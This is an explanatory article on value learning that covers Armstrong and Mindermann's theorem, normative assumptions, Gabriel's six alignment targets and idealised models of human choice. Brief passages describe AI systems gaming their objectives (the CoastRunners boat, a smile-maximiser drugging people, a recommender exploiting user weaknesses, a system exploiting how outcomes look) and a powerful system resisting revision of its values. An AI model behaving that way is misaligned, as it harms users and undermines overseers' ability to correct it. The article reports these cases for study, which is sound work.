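# False but useful assumptions about human preferences in value learning

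## What value learning aims at and why the aim has no formal statement

Value learning is a family of methods for building AI systems that infer what people value from their behaviour, choices or statements, and then act on what they infer. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers commonly use to shape chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a scoring function to those comparisons and train the model to score well on it.

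The obvious alternative is to write the goal by hand. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) gives the usual reason for not doing so, which is that human values seem too complex to program explicitly, so the best hope may be a system that learns them. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, shows how a handwritten goal can go wrong. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple program to recognise happy faces and voices, then building an intelligent system to bring about as many of these as it could. Soares points out that the easiest way to do this is to manufacture huge numbers of small animatronic dolls, and Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. The goal specifies that things should look happy but not their size or moral worth, and a strong optimiser will push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme. Adding restrictions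 does little to help. If the designers insist on real humans, the system can drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly.

Nobody can write a formula for recognising a cat either, but programs learn to do it from labelled pictures, and Soares proposes learning values in the same indirect way. He acknowledges that the training data can reintroduce the problem. If the examples contain happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, but no dolls, the simplest rule that fits may again be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are good.

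### An assistant that orders dinner

Suppose an assistant program will soon order Ruth's weekday dinners. For ten evenings, it only observes as she chooses between pizza and lentil soup. She chooses pizza seven times and soup three times. Twice, over pizza, she says she ought to eat better.

The assistant sees a sample of Ruth's *policy*, the rule that fixes which action she takes, or with what probability, in each situation. Here it is roughly "pizza with probability 0.7, soup with probability 0.3". The assistant needs to know her *reward function*, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Her *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns her reward function into her policy.

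Two accounts fit the ten evenings equally well. In the first, Ruth likes pizza better but is a bit careless, so she picks it only seven evenings in ten. In the second, soup is much better for her by her own standards, but seven evenings in ten she is tired and takes whichever dish smells stronger.

| | Reward of pizza | Reward of soup | Average reward of Ruth's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |
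| Second account | 2 | 5 | 2.9 |

If the first account is right and the assistant acts on it, Ruth gets pizza every evening, worth 3, compared with the 2.7 she averages by herself. This improvement is why value learning is more attractive than plain imitation. But if the second account is right and the assistant still acts on the first, she gets 2 every evening when she could have had 5. The true value lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the right one is called the *regret*. Here it is 3 an evening, or 15 over a five-day week. She would do better without an assistant, since her own choices, mistakes included, average 2.9.

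Her remarks about eating better seem to favour the second account, but only if we assume that Ruth's remarks are better evidence of what she wants than her choices are, which the ten evenings do not establish.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, uses "narrow" for methods that produce the behaviour we want in some limited domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to novel circumstances. His examples of domains range from the very specific, such as learning what food someone likes, to the very general, such as learning someone's life goals and helping with them in the short and long term. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano gives the example of an assistant that understands he wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. In such cases the user can usually see a mistake and correct it.

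In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah (2018) describes the task of ambitious value learning as *defining* the behaviour we would want from an AI system, however capable, by learning a utility function (here much the same as a reward function) that captures what humans care about. Because the task is only to define this behaviour, he allows hopelessly impractical means, such as infinite computing power and data from people in simulated worlds with fake memories of their lives. Christiano describes the same ambition in terms of a system that could keep pursuing his goals if he died tomorrow or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation we would want. It would need answers about population ethics and about which creatures matter, and he doubts that a unified "what I want" exists in many of these cases.

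Christiano also remarks that it is unclear how to solve the ambitious problem even with unlimited computing power. This is because the problem lacks a definition of success. Most hard problems in computing have one, so unlimited computing power would be enough to solve them. A chess program, for example, would play perfectly because the rules define a win.

Readers of Shah's 2018 post objected that people contradict themselves, so perhaps they have no true utility function to learn. Shah answered that one could in principle rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which it is optimal. A commenter replied that "best" was as obscure as "true", since both are normative words that he did not know how to reduce to anything else. Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively. The commenter seems right as far as a formal statement is concerned, because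 knowing that some ranking exists is not enough to identify it. Another reader noted that a person with other life experiences ends up with other values, so the simulated worlds might produce many versions of Ruth with different values. Shah conceded that anyone who takes this view has good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed.

Narrow value learning postpones these questions. Christiano thinks it could go further than it first appears, because a system might learn robust everyday goals such as "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" and help people deliberate about the rest. But he grants that we will eventually want machines to carry out plans no human would have thought of, which goes well beyond correcting errors that people recognise as errors. Shah observes that narrow value learning over all possible inputs amounts to ambitious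 value learning plus a way of getting the behaviour in practice.

### Six candidates for the target

The word "want" in "do what people want" can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six and raises difficulties for each.

1. Instructions: the assistant does what Ruth tells it to do. She types "cheapest thing, fast" and receives a sachet of ketchup. Gabriel's own cases are King Midas and a program that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which went round in circles and never finished the race.
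2. Expressed intentions: it does what she means. This may take a complete model of language and culture, and what she means may still be irrational, misinformed or harmful.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour shows that she prefers, which on the face of it is pizza. But people choose things that harm them, some want to harm others, and those who have had little learn to want little. Everyday choices also reveal hardly anything about rare situations such as emergencies.
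4. Informed preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and informed. Perhaps a Ruth who had studied her blood tests would want soup. Nobody can observe that Ruth, so the designers have to correct the preferences they do observe, and a fully informed person can still want terrible things.
5. Interests or well-being: it does what is best for her, objectively speaking. Gabriel finds more agreement here than one might expect, on goods such as health, shelter and social relationships. Yet stealing may be in someone's interest, and interests alone do not settle whose should give way.
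6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. Now the welfare of animals bears on the pizza toppings too, and somebody has to decide which values count and who gets to choose them.

Gabriel prefers the last, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is hard to operationalise. It proposes treating values as the non-instrumental criteria people use to choose, and cites theorists who have shown how to calculate preferences from such criteria. Formal definitions therefore exist, but there is no agreement that any of them defines the right thing.

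Mathematicians have sometimes closed a gap like this. In the 1930s several of them proposed very different-looking definitions of "computable" and then proved them equivalent, which persuaded nearly everyone that they had captured the informal notion. Gabriel's candidates are not equivalent, since they disagree about Ruth's dinner. The first row of the table can be read as her revealed preferences and the second as her informed ones. Ordering soup loses 1 an evening if the target is her revealed preferences, and ordering pizza loses 3 if it is her informed ones. Both figures are correct, and further arithmetic can't determine which row to use.

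More data will not settle which values a system should learn. Gabriel uses the distinction between facts and values to argue that we cannot work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. If a system learns good conduct from examples, someone still has to decide whose conduct to include, and whether that includes a sociopath's. He also doubts that engineers can finish the technical part first and add whatever values they like afterwards. A system that maximises total reward suits moral theories that maximise a good, such as utilitarianism, better than theories on which rights block an otherwise optimal action. Writing the target as a reward function may therefore already favour some moral theories over others.

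### What researchers write down instead

Most of the field has settled on preferences, usually without arguing for them. The best count comes from *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues. They started from four highly cited papers on training models from human feedback and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of five co-authors read each paper and answered questions about it, such as whether it defines or describes value and whether it treats values as measurable.

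By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Yet 90% treat values as measurable, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% rely on some form of utility maximisation. And 91% never mention whose values the system should follow.

These figures need some care because all four starting papers concern learning from human preferences, so a sample of their descendants will lean towards preferences and utility maximisation. Smart and colleagues say that the high share for utility maximisation is unsurprising. The headline figure is also among the less reliable ones. The two readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but most answers were "no", and readers who mostly answer "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22.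 For the questions on preferences and measurability it was 0.47 and 0.54. The paper's text puts average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen items in its table average about 70%. It is believable that a large majority of these papers leave values undefined, but the exact share is too uncertain to rely on.

Smart and colleagues present the finding as a criticism of researchers, who borrow an idealised agent from economics and come to confuse it with real people. But some of the papers they quote left values undefined on purpose. One, from 2023, explicitly assumes that nobody needs to settle the philosophy of human values before aligning a very capable research model well enough to avoid catastrophe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, allow a more limited use of preferences than either position does. In their view, people construct their preferences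 out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about these and can serve as proxies for them, but are not the target itself. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient, but notes that developers rely on them heavily.

A researcher who wants to prove something therefore has to replace the target with a statement precise enough to reason from. For Ruth, the researcher might assume that each evening, independently of the others, she picks the dish with the higher reward with probability 0.7. Then the dish she picks more often over 25 evenings is the better one with a probability of about 98%, and this probability approaches 1 as the number of evenings grows. This small theorem supports an algorithm that counts her choices and orders the dish she has picked more often.

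The theorem holds whether or not its assumption is true of Ruth. If the second account describes her, the assumption is false, and the algorithm settles on the worse dish with the same 98% probability. More evenings only raise the probability of that error. Even if the assumption is true, the theorem concerns only the numbers Ruth assigns to two dinners. It leaves open, as Gabriel does, whether value learning should aim to act on those numbers.

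Research on much more capable systems follows the same pattern. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. He models the human as an oracle, a function that answers questions, possibly with randomness and errors. He assumes a claim G, that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions from a given distribution, and seeks a debate protocol that is safe as long as G is true. Irving wants claims like G to be plausible in advance, checkable by experiment and convenient for proofs. A commenter asked how anyone could check ε when many of the questions that matter have no known right answers to compare with the human's.

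## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal values without an added assumption

A researcher cannot avoid false assumptions about Ruth by making no assumptions at all. Even with a record of what Ruth does in every kind of situation, a system could not work out from that data alone both what she wants and where she goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Most such methods assume that people act optimally, perhaps with some random noise. But many human errors are systematic, and a method that expects only noise can mistake a systematic error for a preference. So they ask what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how rational the person is.

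### Many explanations of the same behaviour

In their model, a person moves between states and takes one of finitely many actions in each. The reward function R assigns each pair of state and action a number between −1 and 1, and the policy π assigns one action to each state. The planner p maps any reward function R to a policy p(R), so p contains all of the person's good sense and biases. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy π if p(R) = π.

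Armstrong and Mindermann then consider the easiest case for the observer, in which it already has all of π, including what the person would do in states they have never reached. Further observation would therefore add no information.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

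The smallest case is a person who has to choose between a and b, and picks a. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | R(a) | R(b) | What the person picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | a |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | 0 | 1 | a |
| Indifferent: always outputs a | 0 | 0 | a |

Suppose the person is rational, but the system adopts the anti-rational explanation. The system chooses the option it estimates to be worth more, so it picks b, which it values at 1. But b is actually worth 0 and a is worth 1, so the regret is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible loss in this example. If left alone, the person would have picked a and lost nothing.

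Hedging can limit the system's regret but cannot eliminate it. If the system picks a with probability q, its expected regret is 1 − q if the person is rational and q if they are anti-rational, so at least one of these is 1/2 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann use Everitt and colleagues' theorem on corrupted reward signals to show more generally that, for any policy the system follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

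The other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling every reward, doesn't change the ranking. If several reward functions explain what an optimal agent does in one environment, watching it in enough other environments can distinguish between them. Watching Ruth in other restaurants wouldn't help in this way, because π already includes what she would order in all of them.

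### Why preferring the simpler explanation does not help

Machine learning has many results like this, known as No Free Lunch theorems, but they rarely prevent learning in practice. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, for example, and people choose a simple one. The obvious response is to do the same here and choose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that is compatible with the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object.

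1. No compatible pair is much simpler than the policy itself. Given a program for (p, R), one short instruction, "apply p to R", turns it into a program for π.
2. Given a program for π, a few more lines produce three degenerate pairs. One combines the indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. Another gives reward 1 to whatever action π takes and 0 to all others, with a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The last puts a minus sign in front of both the greedy planner and its reward function.
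3. So take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, compute π from it, and build a degenerate pair from π. If the simplest pair needs 1,000,000 bits, say, and these extra instructions need 200, then no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,200.

Ruth's real planner and reward function can also both be negated without changing her policy. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so if her real planner p and reward function R are compatible with her policy, −p and −R are too. The two pairs are about equally simple, so a preference for simplicity hardly helps distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite.

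The three rows for a and b are these degenerate pairs, with 1 added to both rewards in the anti-rational row. The greedy pair happens to be correct in that case, but for a real person it means that everything they do is what they want. On this reading, Ruth never makes a mistake, and an assistant that acts on it can only copy her.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but they only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex. They support the conjecture by pointing to how much detail a sensible pair must contain. In one well-known experiment on anchoring bias, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A sensible account of those people has to specify how strong the bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people of different cultures, and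 even the same person at different times, disagree about which behaviour is rational, and that nobody has found a simple recipe in several thousand years of trying.

This support is weaker than it looks. The sensible pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, which is also very complex. If brains actually applied a planner to a stored reward function, the degenerate pairs would contain the sensible pair plus some extra lines, and a strict preference for brevity would choose the sensible one. But such a small margin depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single character "0". Choosing a language because it favours the sensible pair would introduce an unstated assumption about people.

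The argument also works for physics, so one might object that it proves too much. "The universe began empty, and the law is that the following events happen" is a degenerate split of history into initial conditions and laws. This doesn't trouble physicists, because they mostly want predictions, and all compatible splits agree about what happens. But a value learner needs the split itself, because it will maximise one of the two parts.

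Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent pair about as simple as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest could still meet the requirement. Shah, introducing Armstrong's earlier version of the result, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to the techniques that machine learning uses to favour simple models, though he finds the result suggestive.

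### Normative assumptions

The researcher therefore has to add a normative assumption, which is Armstrong's term in *Normative assumptions* for an assumption that can distinguish between two pairs (p, R) and (p′, R′) that produce the same policy. Observing the person's behaviour cannot confirm such an assumption, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. In the case of a and b, it is enough to assume that people pick whatever has the higher reward for them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), which tries to learn people's biases from data, assumes that a person uses the same planner in every task. This consistency does not exclude a person who always minimises their reward, so the paper needs a further assumption.

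Some normative assumptions are so familiar that nobody thinks to write them down. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example of a person who goes red in the face and shouts insults at you. They are probably angry with you, and that is bad, but a system that knew only the person's policy could just as well conclude that they were enjoying themselves. Other assumptions settle conflicts within one person, such as the assumption that moral values matter more than tastes. If Ruth likes ham on her pizza but thinks it wrong to eat pigs, then under that assumption the assistant should leave off the ham. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system cannot learn values from unlabelled behaviour alone and needs at least some labelled examples, because the labels carry the normative assumptions.

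Armstrong uses anchoring to show how much our judgments of bias depend on these assumptions. In his view, rationality is mostly a theory about what doesn't matter. Suppose people in a quiet classroom hear an irrelevant high or low number, and this changes what they offer for a product. Nearly everyone calls that a bias. Now suppose the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and the offers change in the same way. This seems partly reasonable. If the whole exchange is also broadcast to the world, Armstrong considers the change perfectly rational. The offers change in all three cases, but we judge them differently because we think public humiliation should matter to the buyer and a random number shouldn't.

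A reader of the post applied this to money pumps, sequences of trades that leave someone with inconsistent preferences steadily poorer. Economists treat falling for one as clear proof of irrationality, which assumes that people don't care about things like enjoying the trades. A person who did enjoy them would be paying for entertainment rather than making a mistake.

Programmers supply assumptions like these all the time, often without noticing. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong imagines a company that wants less clickbait on its site. The programmers pick some examples, train a network to find similar posts, label what it finds, retrain it and audit the results. They could use much the same process to identify photographs of dogs, but a dog has a fairly objective definition. Clickbait is roughly what people click on but don't, in the end, want to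 see, so each time the programmers label a post or correct an "obvious" error, they are judging what users really want.

The same could happen with Ruth's assistant. A programmer notices that it orders pizza every night, decides that it has learned from choices she made while tired, and tells it to ignore those choices. The programmer sees this as a bug fix, but in effect it replaces the interpretation that Ruth prefers pizza with the interpretation that soup is better for her. The programmer may be right, but their evidence is their own view of tiredness and food.

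### Speech, brains and shared psychology

The theorem also applies to what Ruth says, because a full policy includes her speech. Her remarks about eating better therefore still need interpreting. One could train a system to discount lies by giving it a database of statements labelled true or false, but Armstrong objects that people supply the labels, so this method still relies on what people say. If we assume that most of Ruth's considered statements about herself are accurate, though, a single conversation could narrow down her possible values more than a year of observing her dinners.

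Evidence about the brain might help, because two people could produce the same behaviour by different processes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a hand that only four tens can beat, but Bob is betting as if he had them. She calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes all the money. Maybe she wants the money and thinks the odds favour her. Or maybe she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and takes his confidence as a sign that she will lose. Her action is the same in both cases, but the two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could see that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, we would conclude that she wants money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, we would conclude that she wants Bob. To draw either conclusion, we would need to know which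 process in her head represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, and brains are not labelled with this information.

Sometimes even an agent's complete program does not reveal its values. In his earlier version of the result, Armstrong describes an agent whose entire program is to press one of two buttons, and to change buttons whenever an outsider presses a switch. The switch could be coercive brain surgery that stops the agent from doing what it likes, a release from tiresome social obligations that finally lets it do what it likes, or a change in what it likes. Knowing the agent's inner workings can therefore rule out some explanations, but someone still has to assume which processes count as wanting.

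People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* attributes these assumptions to an "empathy machine" that evolution has given us. We use it to model other people as versions of ourselves, which is easy for us but complicated for a system that lacks this machinery. A system trained on enough human writing might learn to predict our judgements of each other well, but its builders must still decide to treat those judgements as correct, which is a normative assumption, though a fairly plausible one.

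Armstrong goes further and holds that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation we choose, not a fact about the world. The theorem doesn't imply this. It shows that behaviour doesn't determine a person's preferences, but the person could still have definite preferences that their behaviour doesn't reveal.

### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, takes values to be psychological facts and argues that they have a rational structure a system could use. His main concern is that most of what people care about never shows in their behaviour. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten things the cousin surely values, such as health.

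He proposes that the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes, as the person sees it. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose she values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 30% to 10%. If being vaccinated has no intrinsic value for her, its total value is (−10 × 0.1) − (−10 × 0.3) = 2. A system given her beliefs can predict from her dislike of flu that she will want the vaccine, or infer from her vaccination that she dislikes flu.

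The backward inference assumes that Miriam acts to get what she values. If she is anti-rational and values flu at +10, the vaccine is worth −2 to her, and she gets vaccinated because that is the worse option. Every value inferred from the vaccination then has the wrong sign. De Font-Reaulx treats this ambiguity as a separate problem, so his proposal does not refute the theorem. But once a researcher has assumed some degree of rationality, the proposal lets them draw conclusions about catastrophes and technologies that nobody has yet had a chance to react to. He leaves open what to do about false beliefs, such as whether a system should help someone smoke if they want to only because they think it is harmless.

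### Worst case or everyday problem

Nobody is likely to build an assistant that believes Ruth wants the opposite of everything she chooses. Practical systems have an assumption about rationality built in. The bound on regret also concerns the worst reward function, not a typical one. The degenerate pairs are easy to exclude, since assuming that people's choices are better than chance overall, by their own standards, removes the anti-rational reading. But this leaves both accounts of Ruth's dinners, because someone who chooses well on the whole may still choose badly when tired. The theorem matters in practice because of ordinary disagreements like this one, where every explanation is plausible but they call for different actions.

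Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video recommender with 150 users. Each user has five numbers for what they enjoy and five for the tricks they fall for, such as cliffhangers. A system given all ten numbers, which picked the video most likely to hold the user's attention, got users to watch to the end about 77% of the time. It also left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average value of about −2.4 compared with 0. A system that picked the video they would most enjoy got them to watch to the end only about 46% of the time, but its value to them was about +3. These values depend on the formula that Gorman and Armstrong chose. The simulation shows that mistaking a weakness for a preference can harm users, but it doesn't show how to tell the two apart, because Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance which features were tricks.

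Armstrong thinks that programmers can often rely on their own assumptions, because people are so alike, and that there may be no other way for now. He expects problems when a system moves to unfamiliar situations or when its users differ from its programmers. It is less clear how many assumptions a system needs. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. Gorman and Armstrong think that a full list would be too complex to write by hand, so programmers will have to try some assumptions, see what the system does and revise them. Until they finish, the system is pursuing the wrong values, and if it is already powerful, it may have reason to resist the next revision.

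## Choosing an assumption that is false but useful

Every value learner needs some assumption about people, and any assumption simple enough to prove things from is almost certainly false. For example, a model might treat a person's choice of dinner as the toss of a weighted coin, though people don't choose that way. Researchers therefore have to choose among false assumptions, some far more useful than others.

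Scientists routinely make assumptions they know are false. Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), calls the deliberate introduction of distortion into a theory "idealisation". Astronomers treat the Earth as a single point when they calculate its orbit, and physicists derive the ideal gas law by assuming that molecules exert no forces on one another. Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, accepts that a true model would be better than a false one, but says that scientists never get to choose between the two. They need a false model whose errors they can trace to particular parts and then repair.

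His main example is from genetics. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant mapped genes on a fruit fly chromosome by measuring how often inheritance separated each pair, assuming that genes further apart separate more often. If gene B lies between A and C, the frequencies for A–B and B–C should add up to the frequency for A–C. They nearly did, but for widely spaced genes the A–C frequency fell slightly short of the sum. The shortfall pointed to something the simple model had left out, which is that chromosomes can exchange segments twice between distant genes. The second exchange reunites the genes, so an observer counts neither.

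### Three requirements that conflict

Irving sets out three requirements for an assumption about human judges in his post on debate for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The assumption should be sensible a priori, meaning believable before anyone tests it. Experiments should be able to verify it. And it should lead to good protocols, which here means procedures with a provable guarantee. An assumption that meets one requirement well often meets another badly, as some candidate assumptions for Ruth show.

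- "Ruth never chooses wrongly" gives a very simple procedure, which is to order whatever she picks, but nobody would believe it.
- "Ruth's choices have something to do with what is good for her" is easy to believe, but no procedure follows from it.
- "Ruth picks the better dish with probability 0.7, independently each evening" is strong enough for a theorem and not absurd. Experiments can test only part of it. An observer could count whether pizza follows pizza more often than chance would allow, which would show that the evenings are not independent. But no record of her choices can confirm that the dish she picks more often is the better one, since behaviour alone doesn't reveal values.

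The second requirement also conflicts with the purpose of the exercise, since researchers most want a guarantee for questions whose answers nobody knows. A reply to a commenter who raised this problem about Irving's bound on human errors suggests two partial remedies. One is to get better answers from larger teams of experts with more time, and compare ordinary answers with those. The other is to design for ever higher error rates until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower the rate a little. This second option, which the reply admits "isn't amazing", sets the rate by how much error the system can tolerate while still making progress, so the rate is no longer an estimate of how often people are wrong.

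A doubtful assumption may still be worth accepting if it makes a safe protocol easier to find. Africa and Irving (2026) argue in *Thousand-dimensional structure* that protocols that are safe only under some condition may be easier to find than unconditionally safe ones, so allowing a condition gives researchers many more designs to choose from. Their condition is that the participating AI models are roughly honest, but the reasoning applies equally to conditions on people. They recommend aiming for unconditional safety while planning as if nobody will fully achieve it.

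### What an assumption that is too strong can do

A very generous assumption can be used to isolate one difficulty by removing all the others. Christiano does this with the "easy goal inference problem". He supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, given as a table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

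Christiano grants the assistant the full table because he expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people well and match the performance of experts, and he wants to know what would still be missing. With the full table, an assistant could imitate Ruth perfectly, but to do better than her, it would need a model of which of her choices are mistakes. Machine learning normally selects the model that predicts more accurately, which doesn't help in choosing between the two accounts of Ruth. The model of her mistakes therefore determines everything the assistant does differently from her. Christiano doubts that writing down such a model is any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

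He calls the problem wide open, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves room for a solution that starts from a good normative assumption, and "any reasonable approximation" is a lenient standard.

A false assumption can also suggest an algorithm. Irving describes starting with a procedure that would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, and then strengthening it to cope with the errors they do make. For example, assuming that Ruth's errors are independent led to the rule of going with the majority of her choices. If she errs because she is tired, nine answers on the same evening are no better than one. But asking her on different days may still help, and the idea of asking more than once came from the false assumption.

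The remaining use of a false assumption is to prove that a method fails. If a method cannot work even when the researcher assumes away most of the obstacles, nobody needs to test it in harder conditions.

### When failure carries over to reality

This gives false assumptions an asymmetry. Failure under a generous assumption usually carries over to the real world, whereas success usually doesn't.

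Suppose a method could work out what Ruth wants from her choices on ten evenings, using an ordinary laptop. Given Christiano's complete table and unlimited computing power, the same method could look up those ten evenings, ignore everything else and return the same answer. Any solution to the realistic problem therefore also solves the easy one, so if the easy one has no solution, neither does the realistic one. But a solution to the easy problem may not solve the realistic one, because it may need the whole table when we have seen only ten dinners.

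The argument requires that the realistic method could run unchanged in the idealised setting. This condition fails more often than one might expect.

One way it fails is that the idealisation removes information as well as adding it. Christiano's table contains everything a person would do but nothing about their brain. A method that uses brain scans needs data the table lacks, so the table's limits do not apply to that method. Christiano accepts that cognitive science might provide an answer, but thinks it more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

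Real errors can also be easier to handle than idealised random ones, even though random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose Ruth errs only when she is tired, and the assistant knows this and knows which evenings she was tired. Then the assistant can identify the better dish with certainty from a single choice on a rested evening. If her errors were random, a single choice would identify it with probability 0.7. A proof that one choice is never enough, based on random errors, would therefore not hold for Ruth.

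Finally, the real task may be easier than inferring someone's values in general. Christiano notes that in narrow enough domains people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He thinks inferring goals can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. Failure at the general task is therefore only weak evidence that an assistant that only plans routes would fail.

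### Five common assumptions

Most work on value learning relies on some combination of these assumptions.

| Assumption | What it buys | Why people doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| People choose nearly rationally | A formula that connects choices to rewards, so a system can infer one from the other | Framing, anchoring and loss aversion push choices in particular directions, and many decisions are too complicated for anyone to solve optimally |
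| Preferences are stable and transitive (anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z) | One ranking, which one reward function can represent | Tastes vary from day to day, some people's choices seem to go round in circles, and some goods are hard to compare at all |
| The person knows their own reward function | The system can treat answers and ratings as reports of what the person values | People often work out what they prefer only when someone asks, and some questions are too hard for them to answer yet |
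| The person sees the outcome | A rating of what the person saw counts as a rating of what happened | Something can look good and be bad, and a capable system may learn to exploit the difference |
| Errors are random | Enough repetition cancels them out | The same bias can affect every answer |

The usual form of the first assumption is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of c). The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. In the first account of Ruth's dinners, pizza is worth 1 more than soup, and β = 0.85 reproduces her seven pizzas in ten. In the second account, soup is worth 3 more than pizza, and β = −0.28 reproduces the same choices. Researchers normally require β to be positive, which excludes the second account before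 the assistant has seen any dinners.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give several reasons why the Boltzmann model of human choice is popular. It covers everything from random to perfect choice, it has a justification from information theory, and researchers have extended it to comparisons, stated goals and ordinary language. Their main objection is that it treats people as rational agents with noise added, which leaves out systematic errors. A researcher could add known biases one at a time, but the resulting model would be only as good as the current list of biases.

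The assumption of stable and transitive preferences requires more than it seems to. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) interpret a theorem by Bowling and colleagues as showing that a reward function that depends only on the current situation can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms, including transitivity and completeness. Completeness requires a ranking, or a tie, between any two experiences. Abel and colleagues ask what common currency could measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast.

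Amos Tversky tested transitivity in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) by asking people to choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first gamble gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later one had slightly better odds and a slightly smaller prize, down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The participants saw the odds as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize in neighbouring pairs but the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last, which would make their choices circular. Most of the eight participants showed this kind of pattern over repeated choices. He had selected them from eighteen volunteers because a preliminary test suggested that they were prone to it, so the experiment shows that such people exist but not how common they are.

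Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute even that. Tversky looked at which gamble each person chose more often than not, and they point out that these majority choices can form a cycle even if the person's preferences are transitive at every moment. Suppose Ruth's menu also includes curry. On a third of evenings she ranks pizza above soup above curry, on another third soup above curry above pizza, and on the rest curry above pizza above soup. She prefers pizza to soup, soup to curry, and curry to pizza, each on two thirds of evenings.

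Changing rankings cannot explain every pattern of preferences. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of those three preferences, so their frequencies cannot add up to more than 2. If Ruth had each preference three quarters of the time, the total would be 2.25, which no mixture of transitive rankings could produce. Regenwetter and colleagues used models of this kind to reanalyse Tversky's data and data from more than twenty other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences.

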